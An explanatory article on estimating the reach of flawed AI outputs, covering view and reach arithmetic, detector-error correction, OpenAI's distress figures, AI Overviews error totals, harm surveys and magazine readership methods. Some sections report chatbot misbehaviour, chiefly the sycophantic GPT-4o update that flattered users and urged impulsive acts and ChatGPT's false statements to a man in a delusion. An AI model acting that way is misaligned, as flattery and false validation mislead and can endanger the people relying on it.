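# Estimating how many people a flawed AI output reached

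## What it means for a model output to reach someone

An exposure estimate is an estimate of how many people saw a particular piece of content. Advertisers and magazine publishers have long made them, and social media companies make them for posts that break their rules. The same methods apply to a *flawed output*, which is a single answer, image or other product of an AI model that is false, misleading or harmful. Such an output can reach many more people than those who asked for it, because people copy answers, post them and talk about them. A developer or regulator who wants to know how far a fault spread therefore has to count both the people who asked for the output and those who encountered it secondhand, though good records usually exist only for the first group.

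### From one answer to many readers

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot how to clear a slow drain, and it tells him to mix bleach with vinegar, which releases chlorine gas. The developer's servers log the exchange, so the developer can count how often the model gave this advice and how many accounts received it, provided it can recognise the advice in different wordings. The man's exposure is *direct* because he asked the question himself and sees the output in the product that generated it.

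Most chatbots answer in private, so only the asker is directly exposed to the output. Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X, also answers in public. When a user tags it in a conversation, anyone can read its reply, so the direct audience includes bystanders. There are usually few of them. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 of these exchanges from the feature's first three months in 2025, and the median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. That median is a poor guide to the reach of a notorious answer, though, because answers become notorious by spreading further than the typical one.

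Next the man takes a screenshot and sends it to a friend. The friend's exposure is *secondary*, which means seeing a copy, screenshot, repost or retelling of the output somewhere else. The developer can't count this view. If the man had sent a link to the conversation instead, the friend would have opened a page on the developer's own site, and the developer could have counted the visit. Many people do share links, and Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from public links to five chatbots in *ShareChat*. But screenshots are common too. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) describes a community of more than 390,000 members on the Chinese network Weibo that shares screenshots of its exchanges with a single chatbot.

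Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026), in *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, list reasons for sharing a picture instead of a link. A picture displays properly on a rival platform, survives if the author deletes the original, and can be drawn on. It also denies the original poster any likes or views. They studied screenshots of social media posts, but most of these reasons also apply to chatbot answers, and each helps separate the copy from any count of the original's audience. Screenshots also travel through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal. Outside researchers cannot see into private group chats, and the service's operator cannot read messages that are encrypted end to end, so nobody can count that part of the audience directly.

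Counting becomes possible again when the friend posts the screenshot on X. The platform records how often the post appeared and to which accounts, and outsiders can see the view count that X publishes under most posts. Views that come through X's own repost button are added to the original post's count. But if someone saves the picture and uploads it again, the new post has a separate count, and a researcher has to find every such post.

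Finally, a newspaper writes about the drain advice. The publisher can count visits to the article, but X's figure does not include them, because it excludes views of posts embedded in other sites. A reader who tells a neighbour about the article leaves no record. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, make the general point that no single actor can see every sign of harm from an AI system, because the signs are scattered across developers, their partners and the applications that other firms build on a model.

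### Views and people

A *view*, or impression in the language of advertising, is one showing of an item on one screen. The same person can account for many. According to X's *About view counts*, someone who looks at a post on a computer and again on a phone adds two views, and authors add to the count by looking at their own posts. *Reach* is the number of different people who saw the item on a screen at least once. *Frequency* is the average number of showings for each person reached. IAB's *Anatomy of Reach in Video Advertising* (2025), a guide from the trade association for online advertising, gives average frequency as impressions divided by reach. Turned round, that is the first of the two identities on which exposure estimates rest:

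reach = views ÷ frequency

By definition, views equal reach multiplied by frequency, the average number of views per person reached, so calculating reach from a view count also requires the frequency. That figure can come from the platform's account records, a survey, or a similar item whose views and reach have both been measured. It must cover the same set of views over the same period. A frequency measured on one post over one day will be too low for fifty copies circulating for a month, because some people will see several of the copies.

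The second identity joins the two audiences:

total reach = direct reach + secondary reach − people in both

The subtraction is there because someone who got the drain advice from the chatbot and later met the screenshot is still one person.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 people got the advice from the chatbot, that copies of it collected 900,000 views at a frequency of 3, and that 500 people belong to both groups. Secondary reach is 900,000 ÷ 3, or 300,000. Total reach is 2,000 + 300,000 − 500, or 301,500. The *sharing multiplier*, total reach divided by direct reach, is about 151. A developer that looked only at its own logs would miss more than 99% of the audience.

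In this example, it is more important to estimate frequency accurately than overlap. The overlap must be between zero and 2,000, so total reach must be between 300,000 and 302,000. A wrong frequency changes the total far more, raising it to 451,500 at a frequency of 2 and lowering it to 151,500 at 6. Overlap begins to matter when the two audiences are similar in size. If 200,000 people had got the advice directly, the total could be anywhere from 300,000 to 500,000.

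Overlap between platforms causes the same problem. IAB distinguishes gross reach, which adds up identifiers even if several belong to the same person, from net reach, which counts each person once. A viewer who sees an ad on a phone, a computer and a television counts three times in the gross figure. Social platforms can remove duplicates among their own logged-in users, but not between their users and those of other companies. If the reach figure for each platform is sound, the combined reach is at least the largest single figure and at most the sum of them all. Even then, an account is only a proxy for a person, since people share devices, keep several accounts and run automated ones.

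Published work uses "reach" loosely, so the unit always needs checking. X's help page presents view counts as a way to see a post's reach. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of users who ask Grok to verify posts, measures reach by likes. The number of people who saw a post is well above its like count and normally below its view count.

Discussions of exposure also use two percentages. The *output rate* is the share of a model's outputs that have the flaw. *Prevalence* is the share of all views, on a platform or in a product, that are views of flawed or violating content. The output rate gives equal weight to an answer that one person read and an answer that 300,000 people read, whereas prevalence weights each by its views. Facebook (2019) estimates prevalence by sampling from what people see, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one.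 Reviewers then label how much of the sample breaks the rules. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.10% to 0.11%, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Meta, Facebook's owner, still uses the measure, and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI now helps to produce it. Multiplying prevalence by all the views on the platform gives the number of bad views, and dividing that by the frequency, the average number of bad views per person who saw any, gives the number of people reached.

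### Shown, persuaded and harmed

Reports of AI failures often don't distinguish between four quantities: the outputs a model produced, the people who saw them, the people who believed or acted on them, and the people who were harmed by them without seeing them.

A widely repeated figure about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, counts wrong answers rather than the people who received them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 searches that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. The summaries were correct 85% of the time with one Google model and 91% with its successor. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) recounts that the newspaper then wrote of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure can be reconstructed from five trillion searches a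 year, which is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of those is about 51 million. But not every search produces a summary, and Google disputes the test itself. Even an accurate count of wrong answers wouldn't show how many people they reached, because one person may receive dozens and scroll past most of them.

An estimate of how many people believed an output needs evidence beyond how many saw it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. A chatbot with a record of arguing for wrong answers still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback on which answers were right, and 21% of the time when they did. Multiplying total reach by 48% would be a mistake. The researchers chose hard questions, on which an earlier group of students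 had scored 47% with two options to choose from, so participants often had little reason to stick with their first answer. Conversation also persuaded people considerably more than a bare statement of the chatbot's answer. The man with the blocked drain could question the chatbot and hear its reasons, whereas most of the 300,000 saw a picture of its answer, many of them probably because somebody was making fun of it. The rate of belief may well differ between the direct and the secondary audience, so an estimate of how many people were misled should treat the two separately.

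A count of the people an output reached can miss some of the people it harmed. If the man follows the advice, his daughter in the next room breathes the gas too. A model that makes a sexual image with a woman's face without her consent harms her whether or not she ever sees it. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts how chatbots gave hostile answers about the journalist Kevin Roose in response to other people's questions, and how friends and readers sent him the screenshots. In cases like the last two, there may be only one victim even though the output reached many people. Reach still matters because the damage to the victim's reputation grows as more people see the output, but it measures the severity of the harm rather than the number of victims.

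### What the number is for

The first reason a developer needs an exposure estimate is to decide whom to warn. It can write to the 2,000 people who got the drain advice from its chatbot because it knows their accounts, and for that it needs a list more than an estimate. It could reach the other 299,500 only through a public correction, and to decide whether to publish one, it needs a rough idea of how many there are. Election officials faced a similar choice when Grok gave false ballot deadlines in 2024.

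The estimate also helps determine how urgently to fix a fault. Reports of a problem can multiply because the problem is getting worse, because more people are using the product, or because journalists have taken an interest. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by estimating exposure and harm independently, then dividing harm by exposure. It defines exposure broadly, as the opportunity for harm to occur. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, the framework calls for an urgent response. If exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, existing safeguards are probably working, and continued monitoring may be enough. Companies seldom publish the usage data this requires, so analysts have to combine partial sources. Under the framework, they should decline to give an estimate when experts'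 plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

The number of people reached helps a regulator judge how severe an incident was, though laws differ in how they require it. There is good evidence that audience size can matter more than how bad the content is. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied vaccine posts on Facebook and found that misinformation flagged by fact-checkers was "46 times less impactful" than unflagged content that encouraged scepticism, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news item on the same research, explains that flagged posts did more harm per view but far fewer people saw them. More than 50 million users viewed one accurate but misleading newspaper story about a doctor's death, and it drew over six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined.

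That result depends on the harm per view being modest for both kinds of post. If an output advises mixing bleach with vinegar, a few dozen readers following it in a closed bathroom could be a more serious incident than a million readers coming away with the wrong release date for a film. A regulator who ranked the two incidents by reach alone would put them in the wrong order.

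## Counting affected users from a chatbot company's own records

To count the users who directly received a flawed output, a chatbot company has to define the flaw, find the flawed replies among billions of others in its logs, and count the different accounts that received them. Few companies publish such figures. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published similar figures in October 2025, but the best-known ones are counts of users in distress, regardless of how the chatbot replied.

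### Users in distress and replies that fell short

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares of weekly users and of messages that show signs of three kinds of trouble. It does not give the number of these users, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates by multiplying the rates by roughly 800 million weekly users.

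| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups add up to 2.96 million people, but some users show more than one kind of sign, so the true total lies between 1.2 million and 2.96 million. Multiplying this weekly total by 52 would overstate the number for the year, because a person in crisis for a month appears in four or five weekly counts. In the row on suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

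To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and what good and bad replies look like. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and a detection system then flagged conversations that seemed to fit. OpenAI called the results an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It added that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the reported numbers.

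The 0.15% includes users who tell ChatGPT that they plan to kill themselves, even if it replies well. OpenAI reported separately on how often replies fell short of its own standard. It estimated that after an update to GPT-5, then the default model, such replies were 65% rarer both in conversations about psychosis, mania and other serious mental health problems and in those about suicide and self-harm. They were about 80% rarer in conversations showing emotional reliance. These figures compare the updated model with the version of GPT-5 released that August.

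These are all relative changes, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If 10% of replies to suicidal users fell short before the update, 3.5% would fall short after it. If the starting rate was 1%, the new rate would be 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each received one reply after the update, 42,000 replies would be flawed in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

OpenAI did publish absolute rates from its tests, but it chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The updated model met the standard in 91% of more than a thousand challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, but the remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million to conclude that 108,000 people a week get a bad reply. The improvement in the tests also differs from the improvement in live use. On the general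 mental health test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in live traffic.

The clinicians who graded replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A count of flawed replies therefore depends partly on who grades them, even when the logs are complete.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

No detection system is perfect, and when the thing it looks for is rare, its mistakes can outnumber its successes. Two rates describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The flagged conversations are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

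flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity flags 0.5% of a million conversations. The true rate is 0.002 ÷ 0.797, or about 0.25%, half the flagged rate. Of the 5,000 flagged conversations, about 2,000 are real cases and 3,000 are false alarms, and the detector missed another 500 real cases.

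Specificity matters far more here than sensitivity. Lowering the sensitivity to 70% raises the estimate only to 0.29%, but changing the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.6% or 99.8%, moves it to 0.13% or 0.38%. At 99.5%, false alarms would account for every flag and the estimate would be zero. Likewise, if OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania was a raw flagged rate, a detector with 99.93% specificity could have flagged all 560,000 people by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, and said it had to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. It did not publish the detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected for them.

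A developer can measure specificity by having people read a random sample of conversations and comparing their labels with the detector's. To estimate a specificity near 99.7% to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 46,000 harmless conversations, and the corrected rate in the example could still be anywhere from 0.19% to 0.31%. Reviewers are also scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

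The developer must also measure error rates on the unit it wants to count. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. Among such users, false positives would outnumber real cases by about ten to one if the problem affected one user in a thousand.

The correction can't settle what should count as a flaw, so a published rate means little without the standard of review used. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes that write up medical consultations, found that the share of notes flagged as faulty could go from 28% to 97% when only that standard changed.

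### From messages to people

The number of people who receive a flawed reply can be far higher or lower than the output rate suggests. If each reply has probability *p* of being flawed, it has probability 1 − *p* of being sound, and the chance that *n* replies in a row are all sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one flawed reply is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

provided that the messages are independent, meaning that a flaw in one makes a flaw in the next no more or less likely. With *p* at 0.1% and 100 messages, the result is 9.5%. With 1,000 messages it is 63%. A company could truthfully report that its chatbot errs once in a thousand replies when nearly one user in ten has received an error.

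The formula requires each user's message count, not just the average. If every user sends 100 messages, 9.5% of users receive a flawed reply. If nine users in ten send 10 messages and the tenth sends 910, the average is still 100, but the share drops to 6.9% because the heavy users receive many of the flawed replies.

Flawed replies also tend to cluster among the same users, which further lowers the number of people affected. If a million users send 100 messages each and 0.1% of the replies are flawed, they receive 100,000 flawed replies. These reach about 95,000 people if they fall at random, but only 5,000 if each affected user gets 20 of them. Those 5,000 people have a much worse experience, even though the overall rate is the same.

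Flawed replies are likely to cluster within conversations because a chatbot's next reply depends on the conversation so far. Fortune (2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion during a very long exchange with ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole conversation and found that the chatbot had repeatedly made false statements to Brooks. A count of flawed replies would include Brooks many times, but a count of affected users would include him only once, the same as somebody who got a single wrong date.

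OpenAI's figures allow a rough check for whether flagged messages cluster among the same users, although the flags mark signs of distress, not faults. For psychosis and mania, the share of users flagged is seven times the share of messages flagged. If the flagged messages were scattered at random, almost every flagged user would have sent just one, and the two shares would match only if the average user sent about seven messages a week. If the average is 21, each flagged user sent about three flagged messages. This is very approximate because, with rounding, the ratio could be anything from about four to fifteen.

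A company that has reviewed its logs can count the accounts with at least one flawed reply and report how many had one, ten or a hundred. It doesn't need the formula, which is for people who know only the output rate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI could have made such a count for at least one fault. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

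According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to soften the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the old model back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The faulty version was therefore live for up to five days, the last one or two under the revised system prompt.

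OpenAI had missed the fault before release. The update did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it, and the company sided with them. Users' approval is weak evidence here, since people may well enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it suspected they had helped cause the problem.

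OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Neither statement gives the number of people affected, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. The weekly figure can't be used instead, because some weekly users would not have opened ChatGPT in those five days, and some who did would have used a different model.

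OpenAI's logs could have shown how many accounts received a reply from the new version. Estimating how many received a worse reply than they would otherwise have had is harder, but the company could send a sample of the same prompts to both versions and have reviewers compare the answers. It would then have to decide how much worse a reply must be to count, since one user may have been told that a mediocre poem was brilliant and another that quitting a job in a rage was brave. The count might range from very few of the new version's users under a narrow definition to most of them under a broad one.

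The count also depends on the dates it covers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, the month before the update. The people who sent them said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. A count limited to the five days in April would leave out everyone who had such conversations earlier.

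In 2026, there still seem to be no public counts of the users affected by a particular fault. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a fault that came to light in October, a failure of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to the parents of teenagers at risk. This fault would suit a count well because each alert concerns one teenager. OpenAI could in principle count the accounts for which an alert was due but never went out, though this would omit any teenager whose risk the detector missed.

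### Error rates in Google's AI Overviews

Outsiders don't have the company's logs, so they multiply an error rate by the volume of use. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for the New York Times and found that 9% of the newer summaries were wrong. Several sources have used that test to estimate totals. TechSpot put the number of inaccurate answers at more than 57 million an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gave up to 225 billion a year, which is about 26 million an hour. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, gives the total as "millions" a day.

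The first two totals both start from five trillion searches a year. TechSpot's total is 10% of those searches. Chandler's is 9% of half of them, which assumes that half of all searches produce a summary. The share may be much lower. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. Using 13.7% with Chandler's 9% error rate gives about 62 billion wrong answers a year, or 7 million an hour, roughly an eighth of TechSpot's figure.

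Even that total combines two mismatched samples, trending searches and Oumi's test questions, and neither is typical of what people search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi's questions came from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote for testing models. When no summary appeared, Oumi's software repeated the search several times. It kept only summaries whose cited passages it could find, which left 1,609 for the newer model. Another AI model then judged whether they were correct. Google objected that real users don't ask such questions and that the answer key contains errors. Webb replied that Google's models score within about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version of the set.

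The estimate depends even more on what counts as an error. Besides the 9% of summaries that gave a wrong answer, 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. Counting both kinds raises the error rate to 61% and makes the total nearly seven times as large. Webb found that a third of individual claims were unsupported, while Xu and colleagues found 11.0%. In the latter study, 4.1% of claims conflicted with the cited pages, and 7.0% were not addressed by them.

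None of these figures is a number of people. Google says that more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews. If there were 62 billion wrong answers a year, each person would get 31 on average. That would be about 169 million wrong answers on an average day, so at most 8% of users could receive one that day. Over a year, the errors could reach nearly everybody or fall mainly on people who search all day. Only Google can tell which, because only Google knows how searches and errors are spread across its users.

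### Asking users whether they came to harm

A survey counts people directly, so it doesn't require converting a number of answers into a number of users. In August 2026 the British price-comparison service Uswitch announced that wrong advice from a chatbot had harmed more than five million Britons. *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) includes the survey questions and sample sizes in its notes. The polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 UK adults online in July, and 837 of them had asked a chatbot for personal advice. Opinium asked this group whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem", and 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% were not sure. The 23% is equivalent to 9.8% of all UK adults, or 5.4 million out of 55 million.

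That figure comes from about 190 respondents. If the online panel were a random sample, which it is not, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 4.7 to 6.1 million. The respondents who were unsure would represent another 3 million people. The question set no time limit, and "a real problem" is broader than harm. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset, at 30%, ahead of financial loss at 25% and a health scare at 24%. Nobody checked whether the advice was wrong or whether it had caused the problem.

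Uswitch had a commercial interest in a striking number, since its press release promotes its website and offers its own expert for comment. It did publish the wording of its question, but readers of the coverage may never have seen it. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), a trade-press report, repeated the five million figure without the question, the sample size or the number who answered.

Four UK regulators, which had a less obvious motive for reporting a high number, also commissioned a survey. *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), published by their joint forum, the DRCF, surveyed 4,000 people online in January 2025. It asked users who had noticed a problem with an AI tool's output whether it had ever caused harm to them or others, such as damage to health, financial loss or significant mistakes at work. Of these users, 11% said yes.

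It is unclear what share of all users that represents. According to the text, 70% of users had noticed no problems, which would mean about 3% of users reported harm. But 1,433 of the 2,037 users (70%) answered the question about harm, so 70% may instead be the share who had noticed problems. If so, about 8% of users reported harm, or 4% of everyone surveyed, which is still less than half of Uswitch's 9.8%. The two surveys were eighteen months apart and used different questions and different groups, so the gap is weak evidence about whether harm has become more common.

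People can report only the errors they notice. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, one in nine of those who use AI daily to look up facts said they had never known it to hallucinate, or make something up. If a chatbot made something up in 1% of its answers, a person who asked one question a day would have a 97% chance of seeing a made-up claim within a year. Many of the users who said they had never known AI to hallucinate have therefore probably seen a made-up claim and believed it. Others don't know they are using AI. The DRCF survey found that 40% of people had used AI tools or search summaries without realising it.

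Harm to health is especially easy to miss. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, point out that a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. They describe a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide, which is toxic. He went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, and his doctors learned of the chatbot only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to mention it. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

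## How magazine publishers estimate readers per copy

A chatbot company's logs cover only the people who used the chatbot, and magazine publishers' records have a similar gap. Publishers have audited sales figures, but many people read a copy that a relative, a colleague or a dentist bought. According to Green and Riolo (2013), in *Readership Measurement in the Digital Age*, the American magazine *Life* began surveying its readers in 1938 after realising that its sales substantially understated its audience and therefore its value to advertisers.

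*Circulation* is the number of copies a publication sells or gives away. *Readership* is an estimate of how many adults read an average issue, including pass-along readers, who read somebody else's copy. PAMCo's *Why publications have different readers-per-copy*, a guide from the company that runs Britain's readership survey, defines *readers per copy* as readership divided by circulation. A magazine with 500,000 readers and a circulation of 100,000 has five readers per copy. If each copy has one buyer who reads it, this figure is also the magazine's sharing multiplier, with the buyers as the direct audience.

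Even circulation figures are less reliable than they look. Levine, Morgan and Tarrant (2003), in *Readers-per-copy*, point out that sales figures can include bulk deals with hotels and airlines, and that a copy sold this way is not equivalent to one a reader chose to buy. But readership is more uncertain than circulation, and researchers can estimate it only by asking people what they have read.

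### Three ways to ask

Life's interviewers took people page by page through a complete issue and asked whether they had read it. Researchers call this the *through-the-book* method. *A Fresh Look At Estimating Readership Frequency Distributions* (Morgan, Levine and Dorofeev, 2004) describes a later version. The interviewer finds out which magazines the person has looked at in, say, the last six months, and hands over one issue of each. Weeklies are four to six weeks old and monthlies eight to twelve, so the issues have had time to pass from hand to hand. The person leafs through each issue and picks out the articles that look interesting. The interviewer waits until then to ask whether the person had seen that issue before.

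British advertising agencies took a different approach in 1939, when their interviewers asked 43,000 people which daily papers they had read the day before, which weeklies in the past week, and so on. This method, called *recent reading*, counts people as readers whichever issue they read. It assumes that the number of people who read any issue during one publishing interval equals the number who eventually read a single issue. Suppose each issue of a monthly gains 60,000 readers in its first month, 30,000 in its second and 10,000 in its third, or 100,000 in all. In any given month, 60,000 people are reading the current issue, 30,000 the one before and 10,000 the one before that, which also makes 100,000.

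The two totals match only if each person reads one issue a month and never returns to it. Someone who reads two issues in the same month (parallel reading) counts once instead of twice, and someone who picks up an old issue again (replicated reading) counts a second time. Some surveys remove the repeats with a first-reading question, which asks whether the person was reading that issue for the first time.

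With a *frequency* question, the researcher asks people how many of the last four issues they have read, averages the answers and divides by four. If 10 people in 100 have read all four issues, 20 have read one and the rest have read none, the average answer is 0.6. Dividing by four gives 0.15, so an average issue has 15 readers per 100 people.

### How far the answers differ

In theory all these methods should give the same readership. Shields (2003), in *Selling Print Short*, reprints figures from Canada's national readership survey, which switched from through-the-book to recent reading:

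| Magazine | Readers per copy, through-the-book | Readers per copy, recent reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 5.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| House and Garden | 4.5 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Toronto Life | 3.7 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| TIME | 5.4 | 9.7 | 1.8 |

One cause of such gaps is *telescoping*, remembering an event as more recent than it was. A person who read a monthly magazine five weeks ago may say they read it within the past month. Regular readers would have said so anyway, so telescoping mostly inflates the number of occasional readers, many of whom read other people's copies. If occasional readers stretch "the past month" to six weeks, the survey will overcount them by about 40%.

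That is far too little to explain a fourfold increase. Replicated reading probably contributed, since people keep and reread gardening magazines, while an issue of TIME soon becomes out of date. TIME was also a weekly, and people can usually place an event more accurately within the past week than within the past month.

Researchers disagree about how serious these errors are. Green and Riolo, who worked for the polling company Ipsos, report that the errors from parallel and replicated reading have generally cancelled out in experiments. Levine and colleagues, of the Australian company Roy Morgan, argue that counting the readers of any issue typically inflates the estimated readership of an average issue by 10% to 200%. Both companies sell readership surveys, and Roy Morgan promotes its own method as more accurate. Neither can check its results against a true count of readers, because nobody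 has one. Recent reading prevailed in the United States partly because interviewers could not carry hundreds of magazines from house to house.

People also forget magazines they have read. In 2006 the Dutch survey began showing respondents the six latest covers of each magazine, and in the pilot study this raised estimated readership by 14% compared with the recent-reading method. Green and Riolo attribute the increase to covers reminding people of magazines they glanced at some time ago. Asking about particular issues gave a higher figure than recent reading in the Netherlands but a much lower one in Canada, so researchers can't correct for the choice of method with a fixed percentage.

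Differences in method can also look like differences between countries. Shields shows that separate surveys gave the celebrity magazine People, or its Australian counterpart Who, 4.3 readers per copy in Australia, 8.5 in New Zealand and 9.8 in the United States. When Roy Morgan used its own method in all three countries, the figures were 4.3, 4.7 and 4.4.

A less obvious weakness of the frequency question is that it can be nearly right about magazines on average but badly wrong about one of them, which matters to anyone who wants to know the audience of a single item. Morgan and colleagues compared it with Roy Morgan's main survey for 35 Australian titles. The average readership across all the titles differed by 5%, but the figures for individual titles differed by 28% on average. The frequency question gave Harper's Bazaar little more than a third of the readers that the main survey did,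 and Australian Geographic 73% more. Morgan and colleagues suggest that devoted readers overstate how regularly they read a magazine.

Results also depend on what counts as reading. Some interviewers tell people to include any copy they looked at, however briefly. Others require at least two minutes, and many let respondents decide. Shields imagines a train passenger who glances at the headline on a stranger's newspaper. That passenger counts as a reader under the first rule but not the second. It is similarly unclear whether to count someone who scrolls past a screenshot of a chatbot's answer.

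### Where the copy is left

British newspapers have from just under two to about five readers per copy, according to PAMCo, and magazines have from one to 20. This variation probably depends mostly on how easily people outside the buyer's home can pick up a copy. The average British household has 2.35 people aged 15 or over, so a magazine that never leaves the house has few potential readers. PAMCo cites a US study in which copies in public places averaged 30 readers each, and up to 50 in some locations.

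A few copies in waiting rooms can account for much of a magazine's audience. Suppose that 95 of every 100 copies stay at home and have two readers each, while five go to waiting rooms and have 30 each. The 100 copies have 340 readers, an average of 3.4 per copy, and the five in waiting rooms account for 44% of them. If the publisher places ten of the 100 copies in waiting rooms instead of five, the average rises to 4.8, although the magazine and its circulation have not changed.

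The number of readers per copy also depends on content, because readers are especially likely to pass on gossip, recipes and product recommendations. Monthlies have more time than dailies to gain readers. A free magazine may have few readers per copy because anyone who wants a copy can take one. News can also change the figure quickly. Levine and colleagues report that TIME's Australian readership rose from 353,000 in March 2003 to 561,000 in April, during the war in Iraq.

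### Why readership does not follow sales

A publisher can't measure readers per copy once and keep multiplying it by sales, because a magazine can sell more copies without gaining readers. If a woman who used to read her sister's copy buys her own, circulation rises by one and readership stays the same. The Australian Financial Review sold about 5% more copies on Fridays when it carried its monthly magazine than on Fridays when it carried a different supplement, but Levine and colleagues found no significant difference in the newspaper's readership.

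Readership can also fall faster than sales. In an example that Levine and colleagues give, circulation drops from 100,000 to 90,000 and readership from 500,000 to 420,000. The magazine loses eight readers for each lost sale, although it previously averaged five readers per copy. Fewer copies are available to borrow, and if buyers have lost interest in the magazine, borrowers are likely to lose interest as well.

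PAMCo notes that circulation tends to fall faster than readership towards the end of a publication's life, which raises the number of readers per copy. Scarborough Research reports in *Readers-Per-Copy is Up at America's Daily Newspapers* that the average for 25 leading US newspapers rose from 3.07 in 2007 to 3.30 in 2009. Green concludes in *Can readership fall when circulation is rising?* that years of research have found no straightforward link between circulation and readership.

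Some apparent changes in readers per copy come from the survey itself. PAMCo's *The difference and divergence between readership and circulation* reports that about half of the changes from one period to the next are statistically significant. The others are small enough that they could come from chance differences in who was sampled, a particular risk for small titles.

### Asking subscribers who else gets their copy

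A trade magazine for, say, hospital engineers has too few readers to show up reliably in a national survey. Its publisher can instead ask subscribers how many colleagues receive their copy. Because the publisher benefits from a high answer, an auditor can supervise this survey. AAM, one such auditor in North America, sets out its rules in *Pass-along receivership guidelines*.

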